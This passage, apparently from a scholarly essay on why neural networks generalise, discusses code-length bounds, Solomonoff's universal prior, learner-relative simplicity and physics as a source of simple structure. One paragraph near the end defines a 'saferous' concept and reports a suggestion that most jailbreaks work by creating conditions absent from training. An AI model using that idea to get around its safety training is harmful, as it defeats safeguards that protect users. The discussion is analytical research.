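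Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct the new accounts in three steps. First, among the functions that fit the data perfectly, training favours some over others. Second, the favoured functions have small weights, smooth outputs or short descriptions, so one may call them simple. Third, they generalise because they are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the third step. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an ordinary use of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations.

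The bound above might seem to be the missing theorem, because it applies to individual functions. They reply that such bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if the functions that fit are compressible under it. That is true, but nobody has to assume compressibility, because one can check it after training by measuring the file's size. They also note that Wilson's bound is essentially a classical one, which allows a learner to use many classes at once as long as it penalises the less favoured ones. If each class contains a single function, the penalty applies to individual functions. So the bound explains a small gap with no more assumptions about the world than the classical theory makes.

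Their objection is stronger when it comes to why simple functions fit the data. Compressing the labels of CIFAR-10 shows that they have a fairly short description, but doesn't explain why. Explaining good generalisation by the simplicity of real data is circular if the evidence for that simplicity is that networks do well on the data.

They are also right that the bound does not explain why networks can fit wrong labels with little harm. If a fraction q of all labels is unpredictably wrong, even the best classifier has an error of at least q. A network that fits every training label then has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it has, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink to zero.

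The code-length bound handles memorised exceptions badly. Suppose a 100-bit rule gets all but 500 of 50,000 labels right. Its training error is 1% and the bound adds a margin of 2.7%, so its true error is at most 3.7%. A function that also memorises the 500 exceptions needs about 5,600 more bits to list them. This reduces the training error to zero but raises the margin to 20%, even though the function's true error may be hardly any higher than the rule's if the exceptions are isolated points. The bound is therefore lower when the exceptions are left out, but large networks often memorise them and still generalise.

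### Weighing every possible program

Perhaps the right prior is one that covers everything a computer could do. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. Each program that makes predictions gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and the learner predicts with the weighted mixture. If program i has weight wᵢ and gives a sequence x the probability νᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

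M(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x).

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits. This is at most 100 bits more than the total loss of a 100-bit program with weight 2^(−100), however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

No computer can carry this out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic reason in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence has a definite pattern, yet the predictor never learns it. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's mixture because a computer can only approximate it, and we can never tell how close an approximation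 is.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that the idea tells us much about real learners. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching between two given languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for a particular sequence, the choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture in at least one language. Advice to approximate the mixture therefore rules out no computable method until someone chooses the language, and that choice is itself a bias.

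It is also unclear how much the preference for short programs contributes. The inequality holds for any positive weights, so a mixture that gives every program some weight eventually learns any pattern a computer can generate, even if it favours long programs over many shorter ones. The weights determine how soon this happens, which is what matters with 50,000 examples. Sterkenburg therefore finds Mingard and colleagues' measurements of the prior in small networks interesting but treats them as a starting point, because one still has to find out which data suit that prior.

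### Simple relative to what?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still defend a universal prior. In response to Goldblum's argument, they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why"? We cannot answer this by pointing to past success, because learning a bias from experience already requires one.

They answer this by measuring length relative to everything the learner can already look up, which they call the learner's information vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to specify it. Likewise, a short command can download a trained network with billions of weights. The same function can therefore have a short description for one learner and a long one for another, and the preferred functions are the most accessible ones rather than the simplest in an absolute sense.

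They prove that with this prior, the mixture's loss exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most

the information the rival's code contains about the data, beyond what the learner could look up,

plus a constant that does not depend on the rival or the data. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code already contains part of the answer, such as next year's football results. A further theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such information, even with random numbers. On this basis, they call algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program lengths, the source of the only known answer to the no-free-lunch problem for learning from past problems.

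But this answers a different question from the one about CIFAR-10. They admit that the mixture may predict badly, and prove only that no realistic alternative would have done much better. With random labels, neither the mixture nor the alternatives would do better than guessing. To predict that the mixture will do *well*, we must also assume that the data come from a process with a short description relative to what the learner knows. They prove a result under this assumption too, but regard it as weaker, because a learner's knowledge limits which methods it can use but not which processes generate the data.

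The guarantee also ignores computing time and covers only losses that depend on stated probabilities. If the loss instead counts wrong yes/no predictions, some sequence makes the mixture wrong every time, even though one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that modern networks resemble the mixture as preliminary.

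Their idea amounts to a particular choice of P in the code-length bound. A network trained earlier on 12 million photographs gives many new image classifiers short descriptions, because those descriptions can refer to features the network already computes. The bound stays valid as long as the earlier photographs do not include the examples used to test the fit.

The choice of language also matters for the safety of AI systems. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe under conditions that hold throughout training, and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so no training example distinguishes the two. In a language with "saferous" as a basic word, "safe" would need the longer definition, even though it seems the simpler idea to us. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work by creating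 conditions that never occurred in training.

Researchers can at least test a claim about simplicity if they measure simplicity separately from the result it is meant to explain. In their work on shortcuts, Marty and colleagues predict when networks will switch rules by estimating each rule's complexity from how efficiently a learner can encode the labels while it is still learning the rule. This prediction could have failed, although the estimates depend on the learner and so do not show that a rule is simple in any absolute sense.

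### Does physics supply the missing assumption?

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill the gap they describe. The first is to assume that the world is simple, a view for which they cite Lin and colleagues but which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is to attribute some of the simplicity to the people who make data sets. A collection sorted into ten everyday categories, such as ships and frogs, leaves out most of what a camera could record, and some of its simple patterns may come from the sorting. This works less well for text from the internet, which people mostly collect as they find it. The third is to look for assumptions that hold in one domain, as Batterman and Woodward do with the statistics of photographs.

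Lin and colleagues belong closer to this last group than the label "the world is simple" suggests. By naming low polynomial order, locality and symmetry, they also specify a language in which to measure length. Their sound example shows how much this affects the bound. Suppose the task is to tell apart two kinds of hiss, each recorded as 1,000 pressures and each with a Hamiltonian of the three-parameter form in that example. A classifier then needs only a constant and the three coefficients of the difference between the two Hamiltonians. At 32 bits each, these take up 128 bits, and the margin with 50,000 examples is 3.0%. A classifier that could use any quadratic function would need 501,501 numbers, or 16 million bits, and its margin would be over 1,000%.

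Physics also provides a way to avoid the circularity. Long before anyone trained a deep network, physicists had established that forces are local and that the same laws hold everywhere, so the evidence for these facts does not depend on deep learning's success. The facts are a reason to expect that some simple function will fit data that come fairly directly from a physical process. They are not a reason to expect a simple function in every language, as encrypted photographs show.

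For photographs, the argument from physics remains an extrapolation. The compressed networks of Goldblum and colleagues are more direct evidence that short descriptions exist, and they cover tables about clicks and delays, where the laws of physics explain little. But compressing one data set gives no reason to expect that the next will compress too. Physics gives such a reason for some kinds of data, provided that its laws continue to hold. Physicists infer from past observations that they will, and physicists too prefer simple laws. Physics can therefore explain why a network's prior suits photographs, but it doesn't answer the old question of why anyone should trust induction.
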